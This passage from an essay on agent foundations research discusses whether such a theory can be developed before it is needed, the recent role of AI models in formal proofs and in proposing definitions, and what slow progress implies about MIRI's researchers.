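### The deadline

Even if safe AI needs a theory of agents, the theory may come too late. Muehlhauser quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's description of this work as "philosophy with a deadline", and none of the five historical problems had a deadline.

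Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, made a related argument in 2021. He granted that a complete understanding of agency might basically solve alignment, but asked how long it would take. He argued from the history of science that a field's first framework is usually not suited to the questions later researchers consider fundamental, and that replacing it takes decades at best and centuries at worst. He concluded that alignment researchers could not reasonably bet only on understanding agency.

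Shimi's point about first frameworks fits agent foundations fairly well. Much of its early work was about agents that act on formal proofs, while today's most capable systems are neural networks that learn from data. But foundational problems don't always take decades. Goldwasser and Micali defined security only six years after Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed public-key codes, which anyone can use to encode a message. Shimi was also arguing against relying on agent foundations alone, and that argument is compatible with a few dozen people working on it.

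Expecting a theory to take a long time can also be a reason to start early. If a theory takes 30 years to develop and people will need it in 40, they will have it in time by starting now, but not by starting in 15 years. If they will need it in 10 years, starting now is not enough, and they would also have to slow down AI development. MIRI's turn to policy in 2024 fits this reasoning.

RESI says its approach "has to be" fast enough, which is not evidence that it is. Its better argument is that definitions and impossibility results can improve current systems before the whole theory is finished. Fermat's Last Theorem was different, because a proof for only some exponents left the theorem unproved.

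The deadline affects how useful a theory would be and whether people should work on something else. It doesn't make the questions harder, so it is not a reason to exclude agent foundations from the comparison.

### Using AI on the theory

The deadline would matter less if AI sped up the theory along with everything else. In *What’s the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a discussion from 2026, a researcher who works with David Lorell wrote that Lorell tried to give part of their work to AI models about once a day. The researcher said the models were good at finding known facts and could sometimes combine a few of them into a proof, but were "almost always useless" on anything new. The researcher was still testing two newer models. The discussion appears to predate the mathematical results of autumn 2026, so it may understate what models can do now.

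Resolution has had more success with related mathematics, using AI to produce a machine-checked proof of a theorem about smoothing out sharp points and crossings in shapes. For example, the curve y² = x³ has a sharp point at x = y = 0. Setting x = t² and y = t³ traces the same curve as t moves along a straight line, which has no sharp point. In 1964 Heisuke Hironaka proved that something similar is possible for shapes in any number of dimensions. Learning theorists need this because many settings of a neural network's internal numbers can produce the same behavior, and together these settings form shapes with sharp points and crossings.

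Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 478* that a Resolution researcher first worked with AI agents on a 112-page plan that closely followed the published literature. One agent then directed others in carrying it out. The agents wrote about 600,000 lines of Lean in about a week, at an estimated cost of $135,000. Resolution has already used the code to extend parts of its theory of how networks learn.

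This shows that AI can greatly reduce the work of building on known mathematics. It is only indirect evidence about agent foundations, because the AI agents had a published proof to follow and everyone already agreed on the theorem.

#### Finding the question

In February 2026 a group of mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten problems they had solved but not yet published. An OpenAI model appeared to solve five and a Google DeepMind system six, although experts disagreed about one of Google's proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) reports that the mathematicians also said the test doesn't cover working out what the question is, which in their view makes up most of modern research.

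Since then, AI models have solved far harder problems than these ten, but nearly all were problems that people had already stated. The mathematicians' distinction therefore still matters for agent foundations.

Models have contributed to the earlier stage too. Anthropic also describes a project in which physicists calculated by hand how small numbers of gluons, a type of particle, scatter off one another. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified the very long formulas that resulted, found a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons, which another version of the model proved in about 12 hours. The physicists chose the problem and knew which special case to look at, but the model supplied the statement to prove.

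By November AI systems were helping to propose definitions. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists a proposed way to define the Standard Model, the main theory of particle physics, on a grid of points. But VentureBeat found that people set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies.

So AI could probably suggest hundreds of definitions of a goal or a belief, and the difficulty would be choosing among them. Even for exact problems, people have to check that a formal statement says what was intended. Four days after OpenAI released its October results, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems.

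AI could also help choose definitions. Garrabrant and colleagues judged theirs partly by how many of 17 listed properties it had, and a model could test many candidates against such a list and look for counterexamples like Gettier's. RESI plans to use AI agents to stress-test definitions. A convincing success would be a model introducing a concept that researchers then adopt because it helps them prove other things.

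But someone has to decide which properties belong on the list, and alignment researchers have a special reason to be careful about leaving that to AI. Soares thought it was hard to trust an unreliable reasoner to design reliable reasoning. Hubinger wants models to do most alignment research eventually, but he argues people must keep working on the hard parts themselves, because otherwise they won't know what they are asking the models to do or be able to judge the results.

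### What slow progress says about the researchers

The 13-year record can't show by itself that the earlier researchers weren't very good, though some people will conclude this if AI or a new group answers the main questions soon. Suppose a strong group working on a very hard problem and a weak group working on a moderately hard one each had a 90 percent chance of finding no answer by now. The lack of an answer would then be no reason to favor either explanation.

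It would help to know how the same researchers did on other problems. Their papers on program cooperation and logical induction contain substantial theorems, which is evidence of their mathematical ability. Logical induction also needed a new definition, so they had some success with formalization. But these are their best results, so they don't show whether the researchers usually chose good questions.

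It would also help to know how other people did on the same problems, but few have tried them. Duclaux and colleagues, most of them at ETH Zürich, solved a problem that Critch and his coauthors had left open. But that problem was precisely stated, and it isn't clear how many people had worked on it before. An effort can also be weak because few people are involved. MIRI's research team had only three members when Soares described its approach in 2015.

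Even a quick answer from outsiders would not prove much about the ability of those who had tried before. Both proofs of VP ≠ VNP ended with an old trick that many excellent complexity theorists had missed. A longer comparison would be more informative. If RESI's cryptographers spent several years on logical counterfactuals and got much further than MIRI did, that would be evidence that MIRI's effort was weak. Getting stuck in the same places would suggest that the questions are hard.
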